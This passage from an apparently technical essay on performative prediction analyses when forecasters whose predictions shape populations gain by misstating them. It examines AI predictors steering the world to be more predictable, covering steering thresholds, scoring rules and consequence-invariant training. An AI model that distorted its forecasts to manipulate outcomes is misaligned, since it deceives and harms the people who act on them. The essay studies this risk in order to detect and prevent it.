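Comparing single models by their long-run loss misses this possibility, because the comparison covers only fixed forecasts. The alternating service doesn't need to plan ahead. Each day it makes an honest forecast from what it knows about the drivers, as a service with γ = 0 would. Beating every fixed model is therefore not evidence that a service is steering the drivers.

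The benefit is smaller in the bank example. Without discounting, the best policy forecasts 83.3% for the weaker group if the group's last default rate was 76.7%, and lowers the forecast by 0.91 percentage points for each point the last rate was below that. If the group's default rate starts at 70%, the policy first forecasts 77.3%, and its forecasts then approach 83.3%. Over the whole transition, its losses exceed those of the best steady state by a total of 0.126, compared with 0.133 for a bank that forecasts 83.3% from the start.

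Repeated shocks make the reacting policy's advantage permanent. Suppose random events move the weaker group's default rate up or down each year, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and move the stronger group's equally in the opposite direction. For a given forecast, the expected Brier score is linear in the default rate, so these shocks leave the average loss of every fixed model unchanged, and the best of them still averages 0.1833. The reacting policy responds to the shocks and averages 0.1791. Control engineers would expect this advantage. In *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022) call constant inputs "a very simple controller class" and note that the usual approach to control is to choose inputs as a function of the state.

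### Where long-horizon plans settle

Without shocks, the reacting bank ends up where the best fixed model would have taken it. Control theorists have found the same pattern in many problems and call it the turnpike property. The name comes from a 1958 economics book by Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow, who compared growth plans to car journeys: if the trip is long enough, it is always worth taking the turnpike, even if that adds some mileage at either end. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) surveys the results. In the typical case, the optimal path approaches the best steady state, stays near it for most of the horizon and may leave it shortly before the end. Its distance from the steady state in round t of T is at most a constant times rᵗ + rᵀ⁻ᵗ, for some r below 1 (about 0.8 for the bank).

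Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate the pattern with a fishery. Whether the initial stock is low, medium or high, the optimal plan brings the fish to the same density, holds them there, and overfishes near the end, because a depleted stock has no consequences for the planner after the horizon. A bank with a fixed final round behaves similarly. It forecasts about 83.3% for most of the period, then lowers its forecasts over the closing rounds as fewer future rounds remain to influence, ending at 77.3%. This is still above the 75.9% who then default, because the final forecast still influences the current round.

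These results rest on two assumptions. The first is that each round spent away from the best steady state adds at least some fixed amount more loss than a round spent there, apart from gains that the planner can make only once, such as running down a large stock. This is roughly the condition that control theorists call strict dissipativity. The second is that the planner can reach the steady state from anywhere with a limited loss. If a plan spent more and more rounds elsewhere as the horizon grew, its loss would eventually exceed that of going to the steady state and staying there. The number of rounds that an optimal plan spends elsewhere therefore has a limit that does not depend on the horizon. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) reports that, conversely, strict dissipativity must hold if all near-optimal plans have the turnpike property and the system is easy enough to control.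 For populations, the relevant extension is to mean-field control. *Ergodicity and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2025) credits Sun and Yong with proving the turnpike property for linear mean-field systems that the planner can stabilize.

A planner may have several steady states to choose from. In a one-dimensional example from Trélat and Zuazua, two of them are equally good, and the starting point determines which one the optimal path approaches. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) adds that in some problems no steady state attracts all the optimal paths. When Trélat and Zuazua started their example near an inferior steady state, the optimal path stayed near it for horizons up to about 2.3 time units but left for a better one for longer horizons. If a population behaved this way, a small increase in the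 forecaster's horizon could move it toward a quite different steady state.

Discounting also changes where the forecast settles. With γ = 0.9, the bank stops at a forecast of 81.0%, short of the best steady state's 83.3%, because it gives later rounds too little weight for their gains to outweigh the immediate loss from moving further.

In other problems the best plan never settles. Trélat and Zuazua describe a point that circles the origin unless the planner pushes it. Holding the point still in the best place incurs a loss of 0.5 per unit of time, while letting it travel round a particular larger circle incurs none. Over 100 time units, a path that starts near the resting place and remains there has a total loss of 52.4, compared with 45.7 for one that moves out to the circle. The gap widens as the horizon grows. The alternating route forecast has the same structure, since the drivers'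 delayed response makes the traffic swing back and forth and the service gains by following these swings. For populations like these, the long-run average is still a sensible objective, but keeping one model can give a long-run loss far above the lowest achievable.

### Regret against a fixed model and against the best plan

Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the difference between its total loss and that of a benchmark. In ordinary regret, the benchmark is the model that would have had the lowest loss on the data the algorithm encountered. Brown and colleagues remark that ordinary regret lacks a clear interpretation when the population adapts to the institution, because a different model would have led to different data.

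Kumar and colleagues correct for this by using policy regret, which compares an algorithm with the best fixed model, scored on the populations that would have followed if the institution had deployed that model from the start. They prove that, for convex losses and a population that responds by geometric decay in a known way, an algorithm can keep its total policy regret over T rounds to the order of √T. Its average loss per round therefore becomes no worse than the best fixed model's as T grows.

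Chen and Hanasusanto use a more demanding benchmark, the best plan available to someone who knows from the start how the population responds and can choose a different action in every round. The table shows how the benchmarks differ for the bank with random shocks, giving each policy's long-run average regret per round.

| What the bank does | Against the best fit to its own data | Against the best fixed model | Against the best plan |
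|---|---|---|---|
| Always deploys the stable model (75%) | 0 | 0.0042 | 0.0084 |
| Always deploys the long-run optimum (83.3%) | 0.0044 | 0 | 0.0042 |
| Reacts to the latest default rate | 0.0002 | −0.0042 | 0 |

A policy can have no regret by one standard and still have a higher loss than an alternative. The stable model has no ordinary regret, even though it has the highest loss of the three. In the delayed traffic example, a service that always forecasts one half has no policy regret, but its loss is 0.25 a day higher than if it alternated.

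Dynamic regret compares a learner with a changing sequence of models, but that sequence need not be a long-run plan. *Partially Performative Prediction* uses a sequence of stable or optimal models that shifts as the environment changes for outside reasons, which tests whether the learner keeps up with those changes. In a population with memory, a sequence of models that are each optimal for their own round can still be a poor plan, because each model is chosen without regard to its effect on later rounds.

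An institution may be unable to match the best plan, which is chosen with full knowledge of how the population responds. Chen and Hanasusanto construct populations that look identical until the institution first acts, and whose first response is irreversible, so an institution that guesses wrong can't correct its mistake. For every algorithm, there is a population of this kind on which its expected regret over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/2, so its average regret doesn't approach zero. A better guarantee requires a population that can recover from the institution's experiments.

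## Why accuracy over many rounds can reward inaccuracy now

The far-sighted bank overstates default rates because doing so makes later defaults less uncertain. The same trade-off exists under every proper scoring rule. The expected loss of a forecast f on a population d splits into two parts:

Risk(f, d) = H(d) + D(f, d).

H(d) is the loss of the best possible forecast, so it measures how unpredictable the population is. D(f, d) is the additional loss from forecasting f instead, which is zero for an honest forecast and never negative. (This D is unrelated to the distribution map D(θ).) *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* calls H the entropy and D the divergence. For the Brier score, they are q(1 − q) and (p − q)². For a forecast of an average under squared error, H is the variance, as *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) points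 out.

An honest forecast removes the error D, but the loss can still be high. Perdomo describes equilibria in which predictions match the outcome probabilities exactly but explain none of the variation in outcomes. H is concave, so a mixture of two populations is at least as unpredictable as the two are on average. Under the Brier score, default rates of 20% and 80% each give an H of 0.16, while the 50% rate of an equal mixture gives 0.25. Populations with extreme outcome rates therefore tend to be easier to predict.

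Suppose an institution scores each forecast before the population responds. Its discounted total is the sum over all rounds t of

γᵗ [H(dₜ) + D(fₜ, dₜ)].

The forecast fₜ affects the error only in its own round, but it helps determine the next population and so can change H in every later round. Honest forecasting keeps every error at zero, so another plan can have a lower total only if it reduces later unpredictability by more than it adds in error.

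### Three conditions for steering to pay

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a forecaster who falsely predicts a terrible jam on a road where jams are hard to predict, so that drivers take a more predictable road. An example with invented numbers shows when this would reduce the forecaster's total error over several weeks. Trips on Route A average 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and trips on Route B average 35 minutes with a standard deviation of 5. Everyone now uses Route A, but they will switch to Route B for good if a service forecasts at least 45 minutes for Route A. Each week, after drivers have chosen their route, the service forecasts the average trip time on the route in use. Its loss is the squared error on that week's trips.

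An honest forecast of 30 minutes has an expected loss of 100 every week, the variance on Route A. A forecast of 45 minutes adds 15² = 225 to the first week's loss, but drivers use Route B from then on, and the expected loss falls to 25 a week. This reduction of 75 a week offsets the initial increase after three more weeks. With discounting, the later reductions total 75γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 225 when γ is above 0.75. The drivers' average trip becomes five minutes longer.

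The false forecast lowers total loss because reachable populations differ in how predictable they are, forecasts influence which of them comes about, and later losses count. If any one of these conditions fails, honest forecasts are optimal. If trips on both roads had a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the switch would not reduce later losses. If drivers ignored the forecasts, the service would incur the loss of 225 without moving any traffic. Roadworks might still change how predictable trips are, but the forecasts would not affect that change. With γ = 0, or in the last week of a finite plan, later losses don't count. In all three cases, the D terms are the only counted terms in the general formula that forecasts can change, and honest forecasts set them all to zero.

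The three conditions don't guarantee that steering is worthwhile. With γ = 0.7 they all hold, but the savings are only 175, too little to make steering worthwhile. The savings need to be large here because drivers ignore any exaggeration under 15 minutes. When a population responds smoothly, a small misstatement sacrifices little accuracy relative to the gain, as it did for the bank in a single round. Some misstatement is then worthwhile at any γ above zero, unless the two effects of moving the population up and down happen to balance.

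An institution can also remove the first condition by changing what it measures. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasts on D alone. If a share p̂ of n events occurred after a forecast of f, they estimate D as (p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where the second term corrects for sampling noise. The traffic service's honest forecasts would then have an expected loss of zero on either road, and the false forecast would add 225 to its expected loss without reducing any later loss.

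### A population whose noise is constant

Forecasts can influence a population strongly without giving the forecaster any reason to steer. Let the average travel time μ move a fraction κ of the way towards whatever the service forecasts, so that next week's average is μ + κ(f − μ). Individual trips vary around the average with the same variance σ², wherever the average goes. If the service measures its loss before drivers respond, the expected loss each week is

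σ² + (f − μ)².

Forecasting f = μ every week gives a discounted total of σ²/(1 − γ), the lowest that any sequence of forecasts can achieve. Honest forecasting is therefore optimal at every horizon, even though the service could move the average a long way. Scoring after the response doesn't change this result in this example, because the error becomes (1 − κ)(f − μ), which is also zero at f = μ.

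The result depends on the loss function. If the service measured percentage errors, the same variation in minutes would count for less on longer trips, and the service would gain by lengthening them. The result also depends on the service being able to match the average. Suppose it has to publish one figure for two equally busy roads whose averages differ by 10 minutes. Its best forecast is 5 minutes from each average, which adds 25 to the loss, and it could reduce this added loss by bringing the averages closer together. For a model of limited flexibility, unpredictability should be measured by the lowest loss the model can achieve on a population, which may be higher than H.

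When the outcome is a yes-or-no event, such as a default, the noise can't stay constant as the rate q changes, because its variance is q(1 − q). Any change in the default rate, other than from q to 1 − q, therefore changes how predictable defaults are. The amount of misstatement that maximizes accuracy over many rounds then depends on the horizon and on the population's memory.

### Inaccuracy without any later rounds

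When the population responds before scoring, the score can reward inaccuracy even with γ = 0, as it did for the short-sighted bank. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies how general this problem is. The paper considers an expert who knows that the true probabilities will be R(p) if the expert publishes the probabilities p, and it defines a forecast as honest if R(p) = p.

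Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, there is a response R for which that forecast is the only honest one, yet another forecast has a better expected score. This holds even if a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the outcome. If R is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the probability that an honest forecast is optimal is zero, excluding forecasts that rule out some outcome completely.

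The size of the error depends on the expert's influence. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, if each percentage point of forecast moves the true probability by at most α points, the optimal forecast is wrong by at most α/2. For example, α = 0.1 allows an error of up to five percentage points. Other scoring rules for two outcomes can keep the error below any chosen limit, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that all such rules penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With α = 0.5 and a limit of 0.01, the rule they construct penalizes an error near a probability of two-thirds about 360 times as heavily as the same error near one half. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

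They also simulated 948 random linear responses with five outcomes. The optimal Brier forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities, equivalent to being seven percentage points too high for one outcome and seven too low for another. This error had a correlation of only 0.31 with the strength of influence, and depended more on how far the honest forecast was from giving all outcomes equal chances. The responses were random matrices, though, so we can infer little about any real forecaster from the average.

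Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a false forecast even goes unpunished. A decision-maker chooses whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who lowers only the first forecast, to 20%, gets the second action chosen and an expected loss of about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because nobody takes the first action. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, works through the same example with the logarithmic score and proposes scoring forecasters against one another as a remedy.

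### What makes an intervention deliberate

One can test whether a predictor is planning ahead by comparing two optimal policies, one that counts later rounds and one that ignores them. If the transition map, loss function and order of scoring are the same for both, the difference between their forecasts for a given population is the deliberate intervention.

In the traffic example with γ = 0.9, the short-sighted forecast and the first forecast of the long-run plan differ by 15 minutes. For the bank that scores after the response, they differ by 5.1 percentage points: the short-sighted forecast is 72.2%, and the undiscounted long-run plan begins at 77.3%. If several forecasts tie for best, the intervention is deliberate only if none of the best long-run forecasts is also best for the single round.

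If roadworks really lengthened trips on Route A to 45 minutes, an honest forecast would send the drivers to Route B and reduce later losses, just as the false forecast did. That would be accidental influence rather than steering, because the service would have published the same figure if only that week had mattered.

Self-fulfilling forecasts need not be deliberate interventions either. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts the probability of a bank run. Because readers respond by withdrawing their money or leaving it in, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a short-sighted predictor choosing among these three would be indifferent between 10% and 90%. Even if a predictor chose between those two for their effect on later rounds, the short-sighted test would not call the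 choice deliberate, because both are optimal for the single round. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, nevertheless regards this freedom to choose as the main danger. People consult forecasters to act on the answers, so influence is expected, but a capable system could use the choice to indulge "a taste for worlds that are easier to predict".

The test also does not require human-like intent, so even a table of forecasts computed from Bellman's equation can contain a deliberate intervention. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) likewise defines incentives from a causal diagram rather than from intentions. Under its definition, a question-answering system has an incentive to influence the world if its answers affect the world and the resulting state determines whether they are correct. That analysis covers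 single actions, whereas comparing policies isolates the part of the incentive that comes from later rounds.

### Long-term accuracy as an objective

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* about AI systems that only answer questions. They warn that if such a system maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions, good strategies "might involve making the world more predictable". They treat this problem separately from the influence of ordinary predictions and from the choice among self-fulfilling answers. Hudson repeats an extreme version of the worry, that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

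The warning is a short argument, without a model or an experiment. The decomposition supplies a mechanism for it and shows that it applies only if "accuracy" means the total loss, including H, and the system's predictions can change H in rounds that count toward the objective.

Many predictions have too little influence for this to matter. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites documented exceptions such as credit assessments and the Pygmalion effect, in which teachers' expectations affect their pupils' performance. But evidence that an effect exists doesn't show that it is large enough to reward planning. When influence is weak and the response smooth, halving the influence roughly halves the best misstatement and quarters the gain. Under the Brier score, a best misstatement of one percentage point brings a net gain of only about 0.0001. For an event with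 a probability of 0.3, the sampling error of the average score shrinks to that size only after about 3.4 million outcomes, so training could easily miss the gain. This objection is weaker when the population has memory, because small influences accumulate. The bank's forecast has four times as much effect on the default rate in the long run as in its first round, so a study of one round would miss most of the effect.

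A predictor may also not know how its forecasts affect outcomes. This seriously limits the argument, because a system cannot plan to use an effect that it doesn't represent in any form. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the expert knows R. They also show that methods which hold the latest outcomes fixed while fitting the next forecast, such as repeated retraining, lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. Hudson points out, however, that a system trained only on historical data might still work out its influence once people start using it, especially if it searches possible forecasts for the best expected score.

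Selection can favour steering even when the predictor has no model of its influence. Suppose a company runs the traffic service in two identical cities. One version is always honest. The other is honest except in the first week, when a fault makes it forecast 45 minutes. Over 52 weeks, the honest version has an expected total loss of 5,200 and the faulty one 1,600. The company would discard the faulty version if it compared only first-week losses, but would install it everywhere if it compared annual totals. For this reason, the consequence-invariant training proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rules out both rewarding predictors directly for the results of their deployment and selecting them by those results.

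## A worked example: how horizon, response speed and forgetting decide

A single yes-or-no outcome shows how the horizon and the population's memory together determine whether a forecaster steers. Suppose a service forecasts every month the probability f that a shop will raise its prices, and the true rate is p. Shops that see a high forecast expect their competitors to raise prices and become readier to do so themselves. If nobody influences them, the rate drifts back to one half. Next month's rate is

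p′ = p + κ(f − p) + ρ(½ − p).

The response speed κ is the fraction of the gap between the forecast and the rate that the shops close each month. The forgetting rate ρ is the fraction of the gap between the rate and one half that they close each month, regardless of the forecast. Neither is negative and their sum is at most 1, which keeps the rate between 0 and 1. The service measures its squared error on this month's decisions, which the shops made before they saw the forecast.

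The example and its numbers are invented. Realistic values would be hard to find, because Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has deployed a series of models and recorded the population each one produced.

Two substitutions simplify the algebra. Let q = p − ½ be the rate's distance from one half, where the outcome is least predictable, and let u = f − p be the misstatement. The expected Brier loss of a round, (f − p)² + p(1 − p), becomes

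¼ − q² + u²,

and the next distance is q′ = (1 − ρ)q + κu. A misstatement adds u² to the loss now, and it pays off only if it leaves later rates far enough from one half.

### Adding rounds

Let κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0, with no discounting and a true rate of 70%, so q = 0.2. If only one round counts, the best forecast is 70%. If two rounds count, the service has nothing left to influence in the second and forecasts honestly there, for a loss of ¼ − (q + κu)². The two losses add up to

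½ − q² + u² − (q + κu)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = κ(q + κu), and therefore

u = κq/(1 − κ²) = 0.02/0.99 ≈ 0.0202.

The service should forecast 72.0%. This raises the first month's loss by about 0.0004 and lowers the second's by about 0.0008, which reduces the total loss by 0.1%.

Longer plans follow by working backwards. With n rounds left, the lowest possible total is n/4 − aₙq², where aₙ measures how much the service gains from being away from one half. It starts at a₁ = 1 and grows by the rule

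aₙ₊₁ = 1 + aₙ/(1 − κ²aₙ).

In a plan of n + 1 rounds, the first misstatement is κaₙq/(1 − κ²aₙ).

| Rounds that count | Best first forecast | Total loss if honest | Lowest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 72.0% | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 74.1% | 0.630 | 0.628 |
| 5 | 78.7% | 1.050 | 1.037 |
| 10 | 97.0% | 2.100 | 1.921 |

The misstatement grows faster than the horizon, because once the rate has moved away from one half, it stays there and lowers the loss in every remaining round. With eleven rounds, the formula would give a forecast above 100%, so the service forecasts 100% for the first six rounds and then gradually lowers its forecast.

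Within a plan, the misstatements shrink as the end approaches. The five-round forecasts are 78.7%, 77.4%, 75.9%, 74.2% and 72.2%, and the last matches the true rate, which has risen to 72.2% by then. For a rate of 30%, the forecasts are mirrored around 50%, so the five-round plan begins with a forecast of 21.3%.

### Patience

Now suppose the rate starts at 50%, still with κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0, and the rounds continue forever with a discount factor γ. An honest service forecasts 50% every month. The rate never moves, so the loss is 0.25 in each round and the discounted total is 0.25/(1 − γ).

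A crude alternative is to forecast 0% every month. The squared error is 1 for each shop that raises its prices and 0 for the rest, so the expected loss equals the rate. The rate falls by a tenth each month, from 50% to 45% to 40.5%, and the total discounted loss is 0.5/(1 − 0.9γ).

| Discount factor | Always honest | Always forecasts 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| 0.95 | 5.00 | 3.45 |

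The steering service starts with a loss of 0.5, twice that of the honest service. Its loss is still higher in the seventh round, at 0.266 against 0.25, and first falls below the honest service's in the eighth. With γ = 0.95, its accumulated discounted loss drops below the honest total only in the 22nd round. The honest service therefore does better over the first year, and a comparison limited to that year would favor it.

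Always forecasting 0% beats honest forecasting when γ exceeds 1/(1 + κ), or about 0.909, but it isn't the best way to steer. With γ = 0.95, the best plan starts with a forecast of about 21%, which avoids the heaviest early losses. It reaches 0% in the seventh round and has a total loss of 3.38.

By symmetry, a plan that opens at 79% and climbs to 100% does equally well. The service's objective rewards moving away from 50% but doesn't favor stable prices over rising ones.

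### Forgetting and the threshold

There is an exact condition for when steering from one half can pay. Honesty is optimal there if, for every possible plan, the discounted sum of u² is at least as large as the discounted sum of q². To compare the sums, multiply the values in round t by γ^(t/2), writing xₜ = γ^(t/2)qₜ and vₜ = γ^(t/2)uₜ. The discount factor then disappears from the sums and reappears in the dynamics:

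xₜ₊₁ = √γ[(1 − ρ)xₜ + κvₜ].

Control theorists use the same device. For instance, *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) works with dynamics damped by √γ.

Let X be the square root of the sum of all the xₜ², and U the same for the vₜ. Since the rate starts at one half, x₀ = 0, and the triangle inequality gives X ≤ √γ[(1 − ρ)X + κU]. Rearranged, this is

X ≤ U · √γκ/(1 − √γ(1 − ρ)).

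The factor multiplying U is at most 1 exactly when √γ(1 + κ − ρ) is at most 1. In that case X can't exceed U, and no plan does better than honest forecasting.

If √γ(1 + κ − ρ) exceeds 1, some plan does beat it. The service can start with a tiny misstatement and enlarge it by a factor of 1/√γ each round, which keeps vₜ constant. Then xₜ rises above vₜ, and after enough rounds the gains outweigh the initial losses. The first misstatement can be small enough to keep every forecast between 0% and 100%, so these limits don't alter the threshold.

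| Forgetting rate, with κ = 0.1 | Honesty stops being optimal at 50% when | Effective horizon at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | γ > 0.826 | 5.8 rounds |
| 0.05 | γ > 0.907 | 10.8 rounds |
| 0.1 or more | Never | – |

A slow response alone doesn't prevent steering. With κ = 0.01 and no forgetting, the threshold is γ = 0.980, an effective horizon of about 51 rounds, so a sufficiently patient service would still steer. But if these shops also forgot 1% of the gap each month, no horizon would be long enough. A very patient forecaster steers only if the population follows forecasts faster than it forgets them.

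The threshold applies only to a rate of exactly one half. Elsewhere, as for the bank, the gain from a small misstatement outweighs the penalty. With two rounds and discounting, the best misstatement is

u = γκ(1 − ρ)q/(1 − γκ²),

which is zero only if γ, κ or q is zero, or if ρ = 1. (If ρ = 1, then κ must be zero as well.) So some distortion is worthwhile for any positive γ, unless the rate is already 0 or 1 and leaves no room for it. With γ = 0.8 and no forgetting, the best forecast from a rate of 50% is 50%, but from a rate of 70% it is about 80%.

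These distortions can accumulate. With the same values, a rate that starts at 51% moves away from one half, and the gap grows by about 5% a month. *Discounted LQR* (2025), a paper on the standard linear-quadratic control problem, restates the known result that an optimal discounted policy doesn't always stabilize the system it controls, even though the planner in that problem incurs a loss for being far from a target. The price forecaster instead gains from being far from one half, and once the threshold is crossed, only the limits at 0% and 100% keep its best plan finite. If ρ is at least κ, however, the rate returns to one half and the misstatements fade.

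The long-run loss of a single forecast, as Brown and colleagues define it, gives the matching limit for a forecaster that doesn't discount. If the service publishes f forever, the rate settles where the pull of the forecast balances the pull of the baseline. There,

q = κ(f − ½)/(κ + ρ) and u = ρ(f − ½)/(κ + ρ).

Substituting these into ¼ − q² + u² gives a long-run loss of

¼ − (f − ½)²(κ − ρ)/(κ + ρ).

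If κ exceeds ρ, the loss is lowest at a forecast of 0% or 100%. If ρ exceeds κ, it is lowest at 50%, and if the two are equal, every forecast gives the same loss. This agrees with the threshold as γ approaches 1, where 1 + κ − ρ exceeds 1 only if κ exceeds ρ.

For example, with κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, a permanent forecast of 100% holds the rate at 83.3% and has a loss of 0.167, compared with 0.25 for an honest forecast of 50%. If ρ rises to 0.2, the same permanent forecast holds the rate at only 66.7% and has a loss of 0.333.

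### If the shops respond before scoring

Suppose instead that the service measures its loss after the shops have reacted, with ρ = 0. The reaction closes part of the gap, so the forecast is off by (1 − κ)u, and the rate's distance from one half is q + κu. The loss of a single round is

¼ − (q + κu)² + (1 − κ)²u².

With a starting value of one half, this reduces to ¼ + (1 − 2κ)u². If κ is below ½, a service that looks only at the present round (γ = 0) does best by forecasting honestly. If κ is above ½, the coefficient of u² is negative, and even this service does best by forecasting 0% or 100%.

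The resulting error is largest just above this point. With κ barely over ½, a forecast of 100% produces a rate of about 75%, but with κ = 0.9 it produces 95%. In simulations with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues also found that the maximum error of an optimal forecast rose with the strength of the response up to one half, then declined as the population followed the forecast more closely.

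For κ below ½, the best single-round misstatement is κq/(1 − 2κ), in the direction away from one half. Chan derives this formula with an extra term for a possible audit penalty. If the rate starts at 70% and κ = 0.1, the service forecasts 72.5% and the rate rises to 70.25%.

Planning adds to this immediate incentive. The rescaling argument now gives a threshold of

2κ + √γ(1 − κ − ρ) > 1

for steering away from one half. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0, a discount factor above 0.790 is enough, compared with 0.826 when scoring comes first. The difference disappears as γ approaches 1, and both conditions become κ > ρ, because a delay of one round hardly matters to a very patient forecaster.

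### A more general model of binary outcomes

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, analyse a broader model that contains the price example. They also measure rates and forecasts from one half. If the current distance is p and the forecast's distance is θ, the next distance is

αθ + (1 − |α|)[λp + (1 − λ)π].

Here α is the strength and direction of the response, λ is the persistence of the current rate, and π is the baseline to which the rate would return. Setting α = κ, π = 0 and (1 − α)λ = 1 − κ − ρ gives the shop example.

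They call scoring before the response "rapid deployment" and scoring after it "slow deployment". Their two-round formula for rapid deployment gives the same 72.0% forecast, and their single-round solution for slow deployment has the same threshold of one half. Their infinite-horizon solution contains a square root that is real only if √γ(2α + β) is at most 1, where β = (1 − |α|)λ. In the price example, 2α + β equals 1 + κ − ρ, so this condition matches the threshold derived above. The theorem requires λ < 1, so a population that forgets nothing is a limiting case.

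In the broader model, the clean cut-off at ρ = κ depends on the baseline. Suppose the shops' rate tends towards 60% instead of 50%, with κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2. Although forgetting is twice as fast as the response, the best permanent forecast for a patient service is 70%, not the honest 60%. Forecasting 70% holds the rate at 63.3% and has a long-run loss of 0.237, compared with 0.240 for the honest forecast. Tsoy and colleagues likewise find a lasting bias when the baseline differs from one half. Forgetting still limits how far the service can push the rate and reduce its loss, but it removes the incentive altogether only if the population returns to 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty.

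The direction of the response matters even more. Tsoy and colleagues compare the optimal forecaster with a naive one that repeats the last observed rate. The table shows what their formulas give for a rate that has been steady at 70%, when one round is scored after the response.

| Response | Forecaster | Forecast | Rate that follows | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling (α = 0.3) | Naive | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
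| Self-fulfilling (α = 0.3) | Optimal | 85% | 74.5% | 0.201 |
| Self-defeating (α = −0.3) | Naive | 70% | 58% | 0.258 |
| Self-defeating (α = −0.3) | Optimal | 58.8% | 61.4% | 0.238 |

When forecasts are self-fulfilling, a forecaster who accounts for the population's response is off by 10.5 percentage points, while one who ignores it is accurate. When forecasts are self-defeating, accounting for the response cuts the error from 12 points to less than 3 and also disturbs the rate less. Banning forecasters from modelling their own influence would therefore improve forecasts in the first case and worsen them in the second.

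Tsoy and colleagues find that optimal forecasts can also push the rate to extremes when forecasts are self-defeating, if the response is strongly negative and the forecaster updates faster than people adapt. The forecaster can then benefit from making the rate swing back and forth, as the route service did with its delayed drivers.

A population's response may also be nonlinear. Chan considers a "reversion" response, in which a confident forecast in either direction makes the outcome less certain. If a forecaster says a candidate is almost certain to win an election, that candidate's supporters may stay at home. In Chan's calculations, the optimal forecasts under this response are too moderate, unlike those for the shops, which are too extreme.

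The choice of squared error affects where steering ends more than whether it begins. When the rate drifts towards the forecast, Chan's finding that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation holds at every rate strictly between 0 and 1, except possibly one half. For small misstatements, the thresholds at one half also apply to any smooth rule that treats yes and no alike. This is because, near one half, the penalty for a misstatement and the gain in predictability depend on the same curvature of the rule, which cancels when we compare them.

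The Brier and logarithmic scores give different results far from one half. The logarithmic score imposes an unlimited penalty if an event happens after being forecast as impossible. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the best permanent forecast under the logarithmic score is about 90%, with a true rate of 76.5%. Under the Brier score, the best permanent forecast is 100%, with a true rate of 83.3%.

All these calculations assume the service knows the current rate and how the shops respond. Tsoy and colleagues relax the first assumption by giving the forecaster only a sample of past outcomes. In their single-round problem with α = 0.3, the optimal forecast is 1.75 times as far from one half as the steady rate, so it also multiplies any sampling error by 1.75 unless it hits the limit at 0% or 100%. For some rates and response strengths, the plain sample average does better, though less often as the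 sample grows.

They also ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm that did not know the strength of the response. After some exploratory episodes, its forecasts quickly converged to the values the theory predicts. The simulated population had no persistence (λ = 0), and the algorithm could reset it and try again. A service that forecasts real prices would have to learn from a single history, and each experiment would change the shops whose prices it forecasts next.

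## What repeated retraining does in a population with memory

Many institutions neither plan nor experiment on their population. They refit their model whenever new data arrive. Theorists call the idealized version repeated risk minimization. In each round, the institution deploys the model that best fits the population it saw last,

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, dₜ),

and the population then moves to dₜ₊₁ = Tr(dₜ, θₜ₊₁). A long-run plan weighs fit, present influence and future influence, while retraining considers only fit. Brown and colleagues describe it as an algorithm that only "exploits" and never "explores", because the institution never deploys a model to find out how people respond.

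Retraining still moves the population. Suppose the two-group bank retrains every year, with 70% of the weaker group defaulting at the start and applicants responding by geometric decay (δ = 0.25). In the first year the bank forecasts a 70% default rate, and the actual rate is 71%. In the second it forecasts 71%, and the actual rate is 71.8%. The gap to the stable rate of 75% shrinks by a fifth each year. Without memory it would shrink by four-fifths, so memory slows convergence but doesn't change the final rate. Retraining doesn't use the discount factor, so the bank converges to 75% whatever its horizon, whereas a very patient planner would go on to forecast about 83.3%.

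### When retraining converges

Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if

ε(1 + β/m) < 1.

The constant ε limits the population's sensitivity, so changing the present population or the model by some distance changes the next population by at most ε times that distance. The distance between two populations is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the cases in one must move to turn it into the other. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change, and m is the strong convexity of the loss, its minimum curvature in θ. The ratio β/m limits how far the best fit moves when the data move by one unit. For forecasts of a single number under squared error, β = m = 2, so the condition is ε < ½.

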